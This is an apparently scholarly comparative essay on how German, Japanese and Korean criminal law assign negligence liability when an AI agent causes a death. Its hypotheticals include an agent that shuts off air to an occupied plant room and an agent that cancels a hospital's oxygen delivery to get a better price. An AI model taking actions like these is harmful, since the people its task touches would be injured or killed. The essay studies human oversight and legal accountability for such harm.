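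Finally, the court considers whether this particular defendant, with their knowledge, training and time, could have taken the care required. Inability is not always an excuse, since a person can be negligent simply by taking on a task they should have known was beyond them. German courts have also acquitted defendants because the law could not reasonably expect more of them. In 1897 the Imperial Court heard the case of a cab driver whose horse often trapped the reins under its tail. The driver had asked for another horse, but his employer insisted he use this one. The horse bolted and injured a passer-by. The court acquitted the driver because it could not expect him to give up his job. Modern courts accept this excuse only in narrow circumstances, but it is relevant to employees who have to work with an AI agent they did not choose.

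### The negligence dilemma

The deployer of a learning system can foresee that the system may hurt somebody, but not whom, when or how. Gless and colleagues point out that this seems to support two opposite conclusions. One is that nobody is negligent, because the machine acted on its own. The other is that the developer and deployer are negligent whenever anything goes wrong, because they knew that something might.

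One response to the defence that the machine acted on its own is to compare the defendant with a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills someone, the manager cannot argue that tigers are wild and uncontrollable, since that is why the tiger was caged. Likewise, a machine's unpredictability calls for more care from the people who release it and does not excuse them. The comparison establishes a duty of care, but it does not show that releasing an AI system always breaches that duty, because an AI system may be useful and lawful, whereas a tiger in the street benefits nobody.

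The word "autonomous" also makes the defence of unforeseeability sound stronger than it is. Yuan's *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt* explains that engineers use the word for a machine that can pursue a set goal in surroundings nobody described to it in advance, and do not mean that it has free will. Yuan warns against releasing humans from responsibility too quickly just because a system's actions sometimes seem unforeseeable.

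A defendant could make the same argument in terms of attribution, claiming that the agent came between the defendant's act and the death, like the arsonist at the hospital. Gless and colleagues reject this for two reasons. What looks like spontaneous behaviour by a machine may be the result of careless programming, and if neither the machine nor the people behind it were responsible, nobody would be. The second reason is open to Sachoulidou's objection to convicting people merely to have a culprit. Fateh-Moghadam argues more convincingly that a person can understand a legal prohibition and decide whether to obey it, while an AI system only processes patterns in data. The legal expectation that a self-driving vehicle should brake is therefore addressed to the people who built, programmed and approved it.

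Beck is less sure in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*. She finds it hard to explain why the result is the human's work when human and machine decisions are closely interwoven. But her doubts mainly concern people who cooperate with a machine under pressure, and they are much less persuasive for a company that had months to decide what its agent should control.

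Developers and deployers are also not liable for everything an autonomous system does. Such systems are practically certain to injure somebody eventually. If knowing this were enough for negligence, developers and deployers would be guilty after every accident, however careful they had been, which would amount to strict liability. Fateh-Moghadam objects that this would punish people for the consequences of conduct that the law allows. In his view, punishment confirms that a rule still applies after someone has broken it, and a company that lawfully supplies a carefully tested system has not broken any rule.

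Beck therefore thinks that courts will have to decide how specific the foreseeable danger must be, and suggests that they consider how likely, serious and concrete the harm was. By that standard, some cases are easier than the dilemma suggests. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an agent that has unrestricted access to a company's computers, but it is fairly obvious how the plant's agent might kill someone.

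### Permitted risk

The usual solution to the dilemma is permitted risk, a danger that society accepts for the sake of a useful activity. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany, yet selling and driving cars remained lawful. A driver who obeys the rules and takes proper care is not negligent merely because cars are dangerous. German lawyers also use this idea to discuss the Aschaffenburg accident of 2012, which involved a lane-keeping system.

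Gless and colleagues would have the law treat injuries caused by what at least some AI systems have learnt as a risk that society has accepted. This would apply only if developers and deployers had used the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor the system, and had reacted at once to reports of harm. Gless and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should depend partly on how useful the system is, so the standard would be stricter for toys than for self-driving cars.

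Schäfer proposes a more precise standard. A developer is not negligent if suitable and extensive tests show that the system makes fewer errors than a human or, exceptionally, the same number. If another technology also does better than humans, the system must be at least as good as that technology. The developer must also have taken every reasonable measure to reduce the remaining risk. If a competent person could sensibly check each decision and this would make the system safer, someone must do so.

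The plant's agent might well fail this test. It may be better at guessing whether a room is occupied than a tired employee in a control room, but the fair comparison could be with an employee who opens the door and looks. A simple sensor that keeps the air on while someone is in the room might also be more reliable than the agent.

Beck also considers who benefits from the system, how well its users can control it, and whether they have exhausted the ways of reducing the danger. She would permit less risk to bystanders than to people who have chosen to deal with the system. The energy saved at the plant mainly benefits the company, while the workers who rely on the air bear the danger. A court should therefore tolerate much less risk there than it might for an agent that detects gas leaks.

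It is still unclear who decides what society has accepted. Beck calls for an open public debate and does not want companies' internal guidelines to settle the matter, because they mainly reflect the companies' interests. Until there is broader agreement, a judge has to decide after somebody has already been hurt, which is difficult for developers because they need to know beforehand what they may release.

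### Does permitted risk excuse too much?

Under Gless and colleagues' proposal, developers and deployers who meet strict standards would not be punished even if the system kills someone. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) also examines the possibility that treating a useful but risky system as permissible leaves nobody liable. That outcome does not seem wrong in itself, since nobody is punished for a fatal accident in which every driver was careful. It would be more worrying if careless people also escaped punishment because prosecutors could not identify or prove their mistakes.

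Beck thinks this is likely, because with so many contributors it is often impossible to establish whether any of them made a mistake. She expects cases with clear proof to remain the exception. Like Sachoulidou, she doubts the value of blaming the last human in the process. When she wrote, Facebook's moderators had three seconds to decide whether a post was hate speech, and estimates of how long the driver of a largely automated car needed to take over ranged from 6 to 26 seconds. The harder it is, psychologically or physically, for a person to overrule the machine, the less willing Beck is to treat the outcome as that person's work. But she does not want to abandon criminal law in this field, because compensation alone does not make clear that someone has broken an important rule.

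Other writers do not see a serious gap. Fateh-Moghadam thinks the ordinary law of negligence is adequate for most cases. He accepts that it will sometimes be hard to prove that a breach caused the harm, but notes that the same is true of medical negligence, where people have not found the resulting acquittals intolerable. Schäfer concludes that existing law can "by and large" deal with AI. The main exception is someone who makes a mistake while developing part of a system but neither approves that part for further use nor sells or deploys the system. Schäfer would accept that a few such people go unpunished, and Schiemann questions whether they deserve punishment at all.

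These views conflict less than they seem to. Beck is most persuasive about people who must approve a machine's decisions without enough time or information. Fateh-Moghadam and Schäfer are most persuasive about those who decided to release or deploy a system, because such decisions are few, deliberate and usually documented. German law may therefore work quite well for prosecuting managers but much less well for prosecuting junior developers. That would be a serious problem only if junior developers usually made the decisive mistakes. A case about leather spray is the best evidence that German courts can convict managers over a product that nobody fully understands.

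### The leather spray judgment

From late 1980, a German manufacturer received reports that people who used its leather sprays had developed coughs, fever, trouble breathing and, in some cases, fluid in their lungs. The company changed the recipe, but the reports continued. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managing directors that tests had not found anything toxic. The directors decided to improve the warnings and investigate further, and to recall the sprays only if the investigation revealed a genuine defect. More customers then fell ill. On 6 July 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the directors' convictions. They were guilty of negligent injury for some of the earlier cases and of intentional injury for later ones, because by then they knew what was happening and kept selling the sprays.

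Scientists never identified the harmful substance. The court held that this did not matter if the judges had properly excluded every other possible cause and were convinced that something in the spray was responsible. In a 1995 case about toxic wood preservatives, it held that judges need not even exclude every alternative if the evidence as a whole leaves no reasonable doubt. Critics object that judges can hardly exclude all other causes if they do not know how the suspected one works.

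The leather spray judgment is only partly useful for AI. The uncertainty in that case was about whether the product had made people ill, while at the plant it is about why the agent turned off the air. The prosecution can prove causation without explaining the agent's decision. But if it argues that better training would have saved the worker, the unexplained decision becomes a problem again, and the judgment does not resolve it.

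The court also held that the directors had a duty to recall sprays already in shops. Section 13 makes an omission punishable only if the person was legally responsible for preventing the harm. The court held that the directors were responsible because the company had put dangerous products on the market. It called this objectively wrongful, but did not require the directors to have been careless at the time. Many scholars find this distinction artificial. Gless and colleagues say more directly that the duty can follow from a lawful sale, because the producer created a risk to the public for profit. Gless has called it a "dormant duty to act", which takes effect when reports of harm arrive.

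The court held that every director had to do everything possible and reasonable to obtain a recall of the sprays, and that those who failed to do so were each responsible for the result. A director could not escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted a proposal to recall, because then every director could have escaped in the same way. Directors also could not argue that the sprays were another department's responsibility, because a crisis of this kind concerned the whole management. A director who argued and voted for a recall but was outvoted would not have been liable.

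### When a developer discovers a danger after release

Suppose another customer tells the developer, before the death at the plant, that its agent has cut off the air to a storeroom with someone inside. The person noticed in time and left with a headache. The customer's report changes the developer's duties, even if the developer tested the agent thoroughly before release.

The developer has to investigate immediately and, in the meantime, at least warn other customers or prevent the agent from closing vents. If misuse or outside interference does not explain the incident, and reprogramming does not solve the problem, Gless and colleagues would require the developer to take the product off the market. The directors in the leather spray case made the mistake of waiting for proof of a defect while people were falling ill. A developer would make the same mistake by leaving the agent running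 until its engineers understand the neural network.

Recalling software can be much easier than collecting spray cans from shops. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to disable a function for all customers within minutes, and a court would probably expect it to act correspondingly fast. If customers have their own copies, the developer may only be able to send a warning or an update. The developer cannot be guilty of failing to do the impossible, but it might have to explain why it gave up control of a dangerous function.

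The prosecution must also prove that the omitted step would almost certainly have prevented the death. This is simple if the developer could have blocked the command. It is harder if the developer could only have sent a warning, because the plant might have ignored it. A similar problem arose after the roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall collapsed in 2006 and killed 15 people. An engineer had given the building a favourable report, but the trial court acquitted him because the town might not have acted on an accurate one. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittal in 2010, but the court at the second trial also acquitted him.

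Within the developer's company, the duty falls on those who can order a recall or whose job is to handle such reports. A support employee who promptly passes the customer's report to the right manager has normally done enough. A manager who reads it and does nothing may be guilty of negligence, or of an intentional offence if the manager accepted that somebody else would be hurt.

### Relying on other people

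German law lets people rely on others to do their part carefully, because modern companies could not function if everybody had to check everybody else's work. A surgeon can normally trust the anaesthetist, and a plant manager can normally trust a developer's test results. This trust stops being reasonable when there are signs that the other person is making mistakes or cannot cope. People who delegate a dangerous task must also choose someone suitable, give proper instructions and supervise them. Someone whose job is to catch other people's mistakes cannot assume that there are none.

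Fateh-Moghadam argues that nobody may rely on a learning system in this way, because it is not a responsible person. He compares it to an animal, which a Bavarian court described in 1987 as "not guided by reason" and generally unpredictable. The person in charge of such a danger has to keep it under control. This comparison goes a little too far if it means that a deployer must recheck everything an agent does, because, as Beck observes, there would then be little point in using one. A better reading is that deployers may rely on the people who tested the agent, as long as they use it for the purpose tested and their own experience does not contradict the test results.

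### Who is guilty in the plant case?

The safety manager is the most likely to be convicted. The manager could have calculated that the approval procedure left the supervisor 96 seconds per request. It was foreseeable that the supervisor would approve a mistaken request and that a person without air would die. The manager could not rely on the supervisor to take proper care, because the procedure made that nearly impossible. Avoidability is also easier to prove here than in most AI cases. If the manager had required someone to look into each room before the agent cut off its air, that person would almost certainly have found the worker, whatever the agent had predicted. The manager's best defence would be that they had no power to change the procedure, supported by evidence that they had asked for a change.

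The supervisor should probably not be convicted. Prosecutors could argue that rejecting a request takes no longer than approving it, and that anyone who does not know whether a room is empty should leave the air on. That argument is good if the supervisor was really free to reject most of the 300 requests. But if management expected the supervisor to keep up with the agent, the supervisor was in much the same position as the cab driver with the difficult horse. This defence would be stronger if the supervisor had complained about the workload than if they had said nothing for months. The answer would also change if the supervisor approved this request even though it showed that somebody had just used a key card to enter the room.

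At the developer's company, the person who approved the release is guilty if the company had not properly tested how often the agent mistook occupied rooms for empty ones, or if the tests showed the agent was unfit to control ventilation. A manager who ignored a later report like the one about the storeroom would also be guilty. But if the tests were sound, there had been no warnings, and the developer had clearly told customers to check rooms in person, the remaining risk was permitted and the person who approved the release should be acquitted. A programmer who made one mistake that later tests should have caught would be difficult to convict, because the prosecution would have to show what the agent would have done without it.

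The chief executive is not guilty merely for setting an ambitious energy target. Someone who runs a large company may leave ventilation to a competent safety manager if nothing suggests that the arrangement is failing. The chief executive would lose that protection if the safety manager had warned in writing that one supervisor could not check all the requests, and the chief executive had refused to pay for another or to relax the target. The court could then convict both. It would assess each person's negligence separately, so it would not need the doctrine of joint negligence that Korean courts use, and neither could avoid conviction by proving that the other had also been careless.

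## How does Japan decide who should have foreseen the harm?

In Japan, prosecutors would charge the people responsible for the plant under Article 211 of the Penal Code, which punishes professional negligence causing death or injury. They could not charge the company under that article, because Japanese companies are criminally liable only where a statute contains a joint penalty provision. Article 211 does not define negligence. The courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and whether proper care would have avoided it.

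Avoidability works much as it does in Germany. In a 2003 Supreme Court case, a driver had entered a junction at night without slowing down for a flashing yellow light. Another driver, coming from the side at about 70 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, hit the car. The court acquitted the first driver because they might not have been able to stop in time even at 10 or 15 km/h. If the defendant is accused of failing to act, the prosecution must show that acting would have prevented the harm in "eight or nine cases out of ten". The 1989 decision that introduced this phrase treated it as meaning certainty beyond reasonable doubt.

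Scholars long disagreed about whether negligence is mainly a failure to foresee harm or a failure to take precautions. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the TEPCO case discussed below, Maeda (2025) observes that the courts have never adopted either view and weigh both failures according to the facts. How much a person had to foresee may therefore depend on how burdensome the precaution would have been.

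### Is a sense of unease enough?

In 1955 more than 100 babies died after drinking powdered milk that contained arsenic. Staff at a factory in Tokushima had added what they believed was a harmless stabiliser, but the supplier had delivered a different chemical. They had no particular reason to expect arsenic. The Tokushima District Court nevertheless convicted the production manager in 1973, because anyone who puts an untested industrial chemical into baby milk has good reason to feel uneasy.

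Scholars call this the unease theory (危惧感説). Its supporters hold that a person with reason to feel uneasy must take the precautions that would remove the unease, such as testing the chemical, and is negligent only if they fail to do so. The theory is attractive for new technology because the first accident has no precedent and a company could otherwise benefit from not investigating what might go wrong. The main objection is that after almost any accident, a prosecutor can point to something that should have made people uneasy.

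Most courts and scholars have therefore rejected the theory. The leading judgment concerns an operation on a small child at Hokkaido University's hospital. A nurse connected the cables of an electric scalpel the wrong way round, and the current burned the child's leg so badly that surgeons had to amputate it. In 1976 the Sapporo High Court held that the defendant must have been able to foresee the particular kind of result and the "basic part" of the causal chain leading to it, not just feel a vague unease. The test is what an ordinary person in the same position could have foreseen. The court still upheld the nurse's conviction because she could have known that swapped cables might send a dangerous current through the patient, even if she could not have known exactly how it would reach the leg.

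The Supreme Court took a similar approach to a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel. A qualified electrician had failed to fit one of the copper plates that earthed a high-voltage cable. Over a long period, stray current turned part of the connector into a conductive carbonised path, which eventually caught fire. According to the court's summary of its December 2000 decision, the electrician could foresee a fire even though he could not foresee the carbonised path.

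These decisions matter for AI because they allow a court to convict someone who did not understand the mechanism that caused the harm. *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）* (日原 [Hihara], 2022), a study of criminal liability for AI products, calls this the "black-boxing" of causation and applies it to malfunctioning driver-assistance systems, including the Tesla that led to a conviction in Yokohama in 2020. The study also quotes a passage from a 2016 Supreme Court decision about a gas explosion at a Tokyo spa, which says that an accident caused by a chain of events that looks freakish as a whole can still be foreseeable if each link, described somewhat abstractly, was foreseeable.

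Under the unease theory, harm caused by an AI agent would almost always count as foreseeable, because people who give an unpredictable agent control of something dangerous have good reason to feel uneasy. The verdict would then depend on whether the defendants had tested the agent, limited its permissions and arranged for somebody to check it. Under the prevailing theory, the prosecution must first show that the defendants could foresee this kind of harm and roughly how it would happen.

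The two theories would probably lead to the same result in the plant case, where the danger was obvious enough to satisfy either. They differ more for agents with general tasks. Suppose a hospital lets an agent renegotiate its contracts, and the agent cancels an oxygen delivery to get a better price, and a patient dies. A supporter of the unease theory would ask why the hospital let the agent change contracts for vital supplies without approval. Under the prevailing theory, the defence could argue that nobody expects a purchasing tool to cause a patient's death. The prosecution would reply that an agent that can cancel contracts may well cancel an important one. The result depends on how abstractly the judge describes the chain of events, and the Japanese cases do not settle how abstract that description should be.

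### Managers who fail to organise safety

Many of Japan's best-known negligence trials have concerned people who were not at the scene of the accident. Under the doctrine of supervisory negligence (監督過失), managers can be guilty because they failed to supervise their staff properly or to organise adequate safety measures. After a fire killed 33 people at the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo in 1982, prosecutors charged the hotel's president, who had neglected sprinklers and fire drills. The Supreme Court upheld his three-year prison sentence in 1993. Because a fire is always possible in a hotel, and the danger to guests if nobody had prepared for one was obvious, he could be guilty without foreseeing how this fire would start.

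The courts have also convicted managers of manufacturers. In January 2002 a wheel hub broke on a Mitsubishi lorry in Yokohama, and the wheel came off and killed a woman who was walking nearby. Hubs of this make had already broken in the same way more than a dozen times by 1999, when one failed on a bus, but the company blamed poor maintenance and did not recall them. In February 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the head of the quality assurance department and one of his subordinates. They had the accident reports and the authority to have the hubs investigated. As long as the hubs might be too weak, they had to press for a recall and give the transport ministry accurate information.

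The cause of the hub's failure still mattered. Hihara points out that the manufacturer's duty to recall covers parts that are too weak, while the vehicle's owner must inspect and replace parts that wear out. One judge, Tahara, dissented and insisted on adequate scientific proof. In the plant case, lawyers might similarly argue about whether the developer's model assessed the room incorrectly or received false information from a worn-out sensor that the chemical company should have replaced.

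The Paloma case went further, because other people had tampered with the product. Repairers had bypassed a safety device in some of the company's gas water heaters, so the heaters ran even when the extractor fan did not. Carbon monoxide from one of them killed an 18-year-old in Tokyo in 2005. Similar accidents had already killed more than a dozen people. In 2010 the Tokyo District Court gave suspended sentences to the company's president and its former head of quality control. The president had long had the final say on safety, accidents and recalls. The court held that from about January 2001 he should have made sure the company warned customers, inspected the heaters and recalled the dangerous ones.

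Hihara uses these and similar cases to derive a test for dangers that emerge after a product is on the market. The defendant must have been the person who received most of the information about accidents, and must have failed to consider improvements. The defendant must also have had authority over the product or, if somebody else's act contributed, over that person. The same kind of accident must then have happened again because the company took no action. This fairly strict test excludes an engineer who knows about the danger but cannot order a recall, and usually also a company president who has not been told about it.

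### The JR West and TEPCO acquittals

On 25 April 2005 a commuter train took a curve near Amagasaki at about 115 km/h, where the limit was 70, and hit a block of flats. The crash killed 106 passengers and injured about 500 people. The operator, JR West, had rebuilt the curve in 1996, reducing its radius from 600 to 304 metres, but had not installed a device to slow speeding trains automatically. Prosecutors charged only the former head of safety. A court in Kobe acquitted him in 2012 because it was not convinced that he had recognised the danger.

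The prosecutors declined to charge three former presidents, but in Japan a panel of 11 citizens drawn by lot can review such a decision. If the panel twice calls for a prosecution, the second time by at least eight votes, court-appointed lawyers take over the case. Maeda (2017), in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, recounts how the panel in Kobe forced the presidents' trial this way in 2010.

The Supreme Court of Japan (2017) upheld their acquittals. The law had not required automatic braking on curves, and most railway companies had not installed it there. The presidents had left such matters to the head of the railway division and had little opportunity to learn about individual curves. JR West had more than 2,000 similar curves, and there was no sign that anyone in the company considered this one especially dangerous. The court rejected the court-appointed lawyers' argument that it was enough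 to know that a train will derail if its driver goes much too fast.

The TEPCO case concerned the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. The charge covered 13 injuries and the deaths of 44 hospital patients and nursing home residents who did not survive the long evacuation. In 2002 a government body had estimated that an earthquake off the coast could cause a very large tsunami. Using that estimate, TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The main buildings stood only 10 metres above the reference level. The company asked outside experts to study the estimate further and had built no defences against such a wave by the time one came. Prosecutors again refused to charge anyone, and a citizens' panel again overruled them.

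In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents; the former chairman had died the year before. The court did not consider the 2002 estimate reliable enough to show them a realistic possibility of a tsunami that high. The prosecution's task was also harder because the trial court had found that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and the executives needed a stronger reason to do that than to order another study. In a civil case, a Tokyo court had found the estimate "scientifically credible" and held former executives liable in 2022, but an appeal court overturned that ruling in June 2025, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

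These acquittals are hard to reconcile with the Ikoma and hotel cases. If it is foreseeable that a hotel may one day burn down, why is it not foreseeable that a train driver may take a curve too fast? One difference is that the hotel's president had not taken precautions the law already required, and the electrician in the tunnel had made a clear mistake himself, while the presidents of JR West had done what most railways did. The courts seem to require that people had more specific information about the danger if they were further from it and had not broken an established rule. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes an industry's bad habits a defence and gives top managers a reason not to ask for details.

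The size of the company also matters, because the president of a small firm is much more likely to know which driver lacks experience than the president of JR West is to know about a particular curve. In January 2016 a ski-tour bus came off a mountain road near Karuizawa, killing 15 people, including both drivers. Funayama's *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯* discusses the June 2023 judgment in which the Nagano District Court convicted the bus company's president and its operations manager, who both appealed. The JR West and TEPCO cases do not show that senior executives of large companies are immune, since those cases reached court only because citizens overruled professional prosecutors who had expected to lose.

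### Hihara's duties for developers, providers, users and owners

Like Gless and colleagues, Hihara treats an AI system's unpredictability as a reason for more care rather than an excuse. Then the important question is which duties each person has.

Developers have the most duties. They must design and build the product to the current state of science and technology, warn users of its dangers, and monitor it after its release. Hihara cites a Japanese industrial standard for personal care robots, JIS B 8445, which distinguishes harmless mistakes from unacceptable ones. For example, a robot may bring coffee instead of water, but it may not bring a drink in a broken cup. The standard recommends either making the robot's judgement more reliable, for instance with better sensors, or limiting the effects of a wrong judgement. Under the second method, the plant's agent could reduce the air to a room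 but never shut it off.

Hihara expects more of a developer's warnings the more the system can learn. Monitoring is also particularly important, because some dangers will appear only in use. Hihara would also require developers to try to build systems that can explain their decisions. This would partly protect the developers. The Ikoma decision allows a court to convict without knowing the exact mechanism, so a developer that cannot explain its system may find it hard to show that something else caused the accident.

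Hihara's doctoral thesis (2023) extends the analysis to service providers' staff and licensing officials. Staff who supply maps to self-driving cars, for example, may be negligent if they could have known that an error might kill someone and could have prevented it. Officials can be guilty if they had the expertise to see from the application that the product was unsafe. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a health ministry official over HIV-contaminated blood products.

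Users must follow the developer's instructions and report suspicious behaviour promptly, but Hihara thinks demanding much more of them would be excessive. Owners who let others use a system must explain how it works and maintain it, and they must not hand it over if they know it may be unsafe. If a user ignores the developer's instructions and injures a third party, Hihara would normally hold the user responsible, not the developer.

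In one of Hihara's examples, which is close to the plant case, an industrial robot that adjusts its own sensors through learning fails to recognise a worker as a human being and crushes the worker to death. Hihara would convict the manager in charge of the robot if the manager's authority included protecting the worker and the danger created by neglecting that duty led to the death. The result is different for a person who merely benefits from a care robot, because that person could probably not have prevented the robot from running over somebody else. The organisation's staff who operate the robot may still be liable.

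Hihara argues that breaching a duty is not enough for a conviction, and wants legislation or official guidelines to define the duties in advance, because judges could otherwise invent them after an accident. Japan has done little to define them so far. Japanese law contains no general duty to have a human oversee an AI system, according to The Legal 500, a legal directory. The economy ministry's guide to liability for AI covers civil claims. Hihara also considers it too early to rely on permitted risk, since the existing standards are too vague to show what is permitted.

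### Does prosecuting individuals make accidents more likely?

Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, doubts that courts should look for a negligent individual at all. In remarks that Hihara quotes, he argues that people often act reasonably given the position their company has put them in. If the court punishes one of them and the company does not change, the next person in the job will do the same. Inatani mentions a company where quality fraud continued after managers had received criminal penalties. He also asks how the authorities can get information that only the company has. An engineer who may face prosecution has good reason to stay silent and a constitutional right to do so. Inatani would therefore prosecute individuals only where this is effective, and would put more pressure on companies to disclose and correct their mistakes.

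JR West's history offers some support for this view. In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, the Chinese version of a statement it drew up almost 16 years after the derailment, the company calls the derailment an "organisational accident" and asks why it had used retraining that drivers regarded as punishment. The driver had overshot a station shortly before the crash, and the official investigators thought the retraining system might have contributed to his distraction. But an employer imposed this punishment, so the example is better evidence about blame in general than about criminal law.

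People also conceal evidence. After a goods train derailed in Hokkaido in September 2013, investigators asked the railway for its latest track measurements. According to a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, employees changed one figure from 39 to 25 before handing over the records. The court fined the company ¥1 million for this and other false reports, and acquitted three individuals. The case shows that the law can punish false reports separately, without promising immunity for the accident, though it can do little about an employee who keeps quiet.

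The reply to Inatani is that a fine has very little effect on the managers who made the decision, while the prospect of a trial may make them read the next accident report more carefully. Victims may also want a court to establish what particular people knew. More than 5,700 Fukushima residents supported the case against TEPCO's executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, and the company's engineers testified at the trial. Hihara also fears that calling a death caused by AI an unfortunate accident would offend the public's sense of justice, and thinks Inatani's approach would require a different idea of punishment.

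Inatani's argument is strongest for employees who made an ordinary mistake in a badly designed system, because their evidence is valuable and punishing them changes little. It is much weaker for cases like Mitsubishi and Paloma, where the companies had already received reports they should have learnt from and the defendants had the power to act on them.

### The plant case in Japan

The safety manager is again the most likely to be convicted. The approval procedure was plainly unworkable, even on a normal day, and under the Ikoma decision the manager did not need to understand how the agent judged whether a room was empty. This case differs from that of JR West's head of safety, whose acquittal the defence would cite, because the railway employed trained drivers who nearly always braked for the curve. Checking rooms in person would also have been an easy precaution. It would have protected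 every room without closing the plant or requiring anyone to know which room was the most dangerous.

The supervisor should probably be acquitted, as in Germany, but this is less certain in Japan because its courts do convict people at the bottom of the hierarchy, like the nurse in Sapporo. In 2011, a river boat capsized on the Tenryu, killing five people. The trial court convicted a surviving boatman and two people with supervisory duties, but the Tokyo High Court acquitted one of those two in 2017, as Maeda's *天竜川舟下り事故と監督責任* (2017) reports. Even so, Japanese prosecutors may drop a case they could prove, and an overworked employee who cooperated with the investigation would be a good candidate.

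At the developer's company, whether the person who approved the release is guilty again depends on how good the tests were and what the company told its customers. The earlier incident in another customer's storeroom would make the case resemble Mitsubishi and Paloma. A manager who received the report of that incident and could have disabled the function, but did nothing, would probably be guilty. The chemical company's poor approval procedure would not necessarily protect the manager, since Paloma's president was convicted even though repairers had tampered with the product. Those cases involved a series of accidents and this one only a single earlier report, but that report described almost exactly what later happened at the plant.

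The chief executive would be acquitted on the facts known so far, because knowing that AI agents make mistakes is as general as knowing that trains derail if they go too fast. A written warning about the agent's errors or the supervisor's workload would make the chief executive's position much more like that of Paloma's president, especially if nobody else had the authority to act on it.

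## Whom does Korea punish, and when do top managers answer for an accident?

In South Korea, after an accident like the one at the plant, prosecutors can charge the people who handled the danger with negligence and a top manager with failing to build a safety system. Korean courts also convict careless people jointly, so prosecutors don't always have to prove whose error was decisive.

### Occupational negligence

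The negligence charge would normally fall under Article 268 of the Criminal Act, which covers occupational or gross negligence causing death or injury. The courts treat an activity as occupational if a person does it continuously because of their position in society, and if it is dangerous in itself or consists of protecting others from danger. The Supreme Court has held that an owner who merely rented out part of a building and occasionally repaired it did not meet this test. Someone whose job is to run a plant's ventilation or approve an agent's requests clearly does. Someone who lets an agent control the heating at home would normally face only the lighter penalty for ordinary negligence.

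Judges compare the defendant with an ordinary person doing the same work in the same position. For workplace accidents, they base much of the duty of care on the Occupational Safety and Health Act and its detailed regulations. The South Korean Supreme Court case *2023도12316* (2023) concerned a heat shield that fell on a contractor's employee and killed him. Prosecutors accused the chief executive, who was also in charge of safety, of failing to draw up a work plan for handling heavy loads. Such regulations give much less guidance on how many of an agent's requests one person can approve. A court would have to work that out from general principles, perhaps with help from newer statutes such as the AI Basic Act.

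The Supreme Court explained in August 2025 that a company that controls a workplace owes most of the statutory duties to its contractors' workers as well. The company does not have to direct how those workers behave, for instance by telling them to wear protective equipment. It was therefore no defence for the people responsible at the chemical company that the dead worker was a cleaner from another firm.

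### Joint negligence

Under Article 30 of the Criminal Act, people who commit a crime jointly are each punishable as principal offenders. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to negligence since 1962. Joint offenders therefore cannot rely on Article 19, which seems to lead to acquittal if nobody can establish whose carelessness caused the harm.

The Supreme Court used joint negligence after two disasters in Seoul. In October 1994 part of the Seongsu Bridge fell into the Han River, killing 32 people. The builders had done poor work and city officials had supervised them badly. In 1997 the court held that such a bridge lasts only if the builders, the supervising officials and the officials who maintain it all do their jobs properly. It reasoned that they could all easily foresee that mistakes at several stages might together bring the bridge down, even if no single mistake would. They therefore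 shared responsibility, except for anyone who had not been careless or whose carelessness had not contributed to the collapse. The court also found that the defendants had been in contact and shared the goal of building a safe bridge.

The Sampoong department store collapsed in June 1995, killing 502 people. The Supreme Court again upheld joint convictions, this time of people who had helped plan, design, build or maintain the store. These judgments seem well suited to the "problem of many hands" in AI development.

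Most German lawyers reject joint negligence. Section 25(2) of the German Criminal Code also covers people who commit an offence jointly, but the usual view is that this requires a joint decision to commit it, which careless people have not made. A German court therefore has to establish that each defendant's own carelessness contributed to the death. Many Korean scholars also reject joint negligence, objecting that it can make a person answer for a result that the prosecution could not have traced to that person alone. The objection is serious, although the prosecution must still prove that each defendant was careless.

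A court can sometimes reach the same result by defining each person's duty more broadly. In 2023 the Korean Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two smokers who threw cigarette ends near a waste collection area, which then caught fire. Nobody could prove whose cigarette started the fire, but each smoker could have foreseen a fire from either cigarette and should have checked that both were out. This reasoning applies much better to people standing next to each other than to companies on different continents.

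### The humidifier disinfectant cases

From 1994, companies in South Korea sold disinfectants for humidifier water, and users inhaled the chemicals in the mist. By November 2025 the authorities had recognised 5,942 victims under the compensation statute, according to *韩国加湿器杀菌剂事件被定为“社会惨案”* (黎, 2025). In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of people responsible for disinfectants based on the chemical PHMG, including the former head of Oxy Reckitt Benckiser.

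Another trial concerned 13 people involved with products based on a different mixture, CMIT/MIT. The charges covered 98 victims, of whom 94 had also used PHMG products. The trial court acquitted the defendants, but the Seoul High Court convicted them in January 2024. It sentenced three former executives of SK Chemical and Aekyung Industrial to four years in prison, according to the news report *Former CEOs of SK and Aekyung sentenced to prison for selling toxic humidifier sterilizer*.

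The High Court treated the makers of both kinds of disinfectant as joint offenders. It argued that consumers can be expected to use several competing products, that nobody could work out how much each had contributed to a victim's illness, and that a common duty would help prevent such disasters. It therefore rejected the argument that the prosecution had come too late. It did not decide whether the defendants' own carelessness had caused the victims' injuries.

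The Supreme Court overturned the convictions and sent the case back in December 2024 (*2024도1856*). People are jointly negligent only if they were in contact with one another or were jointly aware of the breach of duty. The two groups had worked separately, without exchanging views. Their products had entirely different main ingredients, and neither was an improved version of the other. The Supreme Court thought the High Court's policy arguments were irrelevant because they had nothing to do with what the defendants knew or intended. It warned that if such arguments were enough, joint negligence would expand without limit now that people can easily buy products from abroad online.

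The Supreme Court still left open the possibility of finding a shared awareness or tacit understanding between makers who never communicated explicitly. This could apply when a company releases a product with the same or similar main elements as an existing one, or a partly improved version of it, and the products' common defects together injure people who use both.

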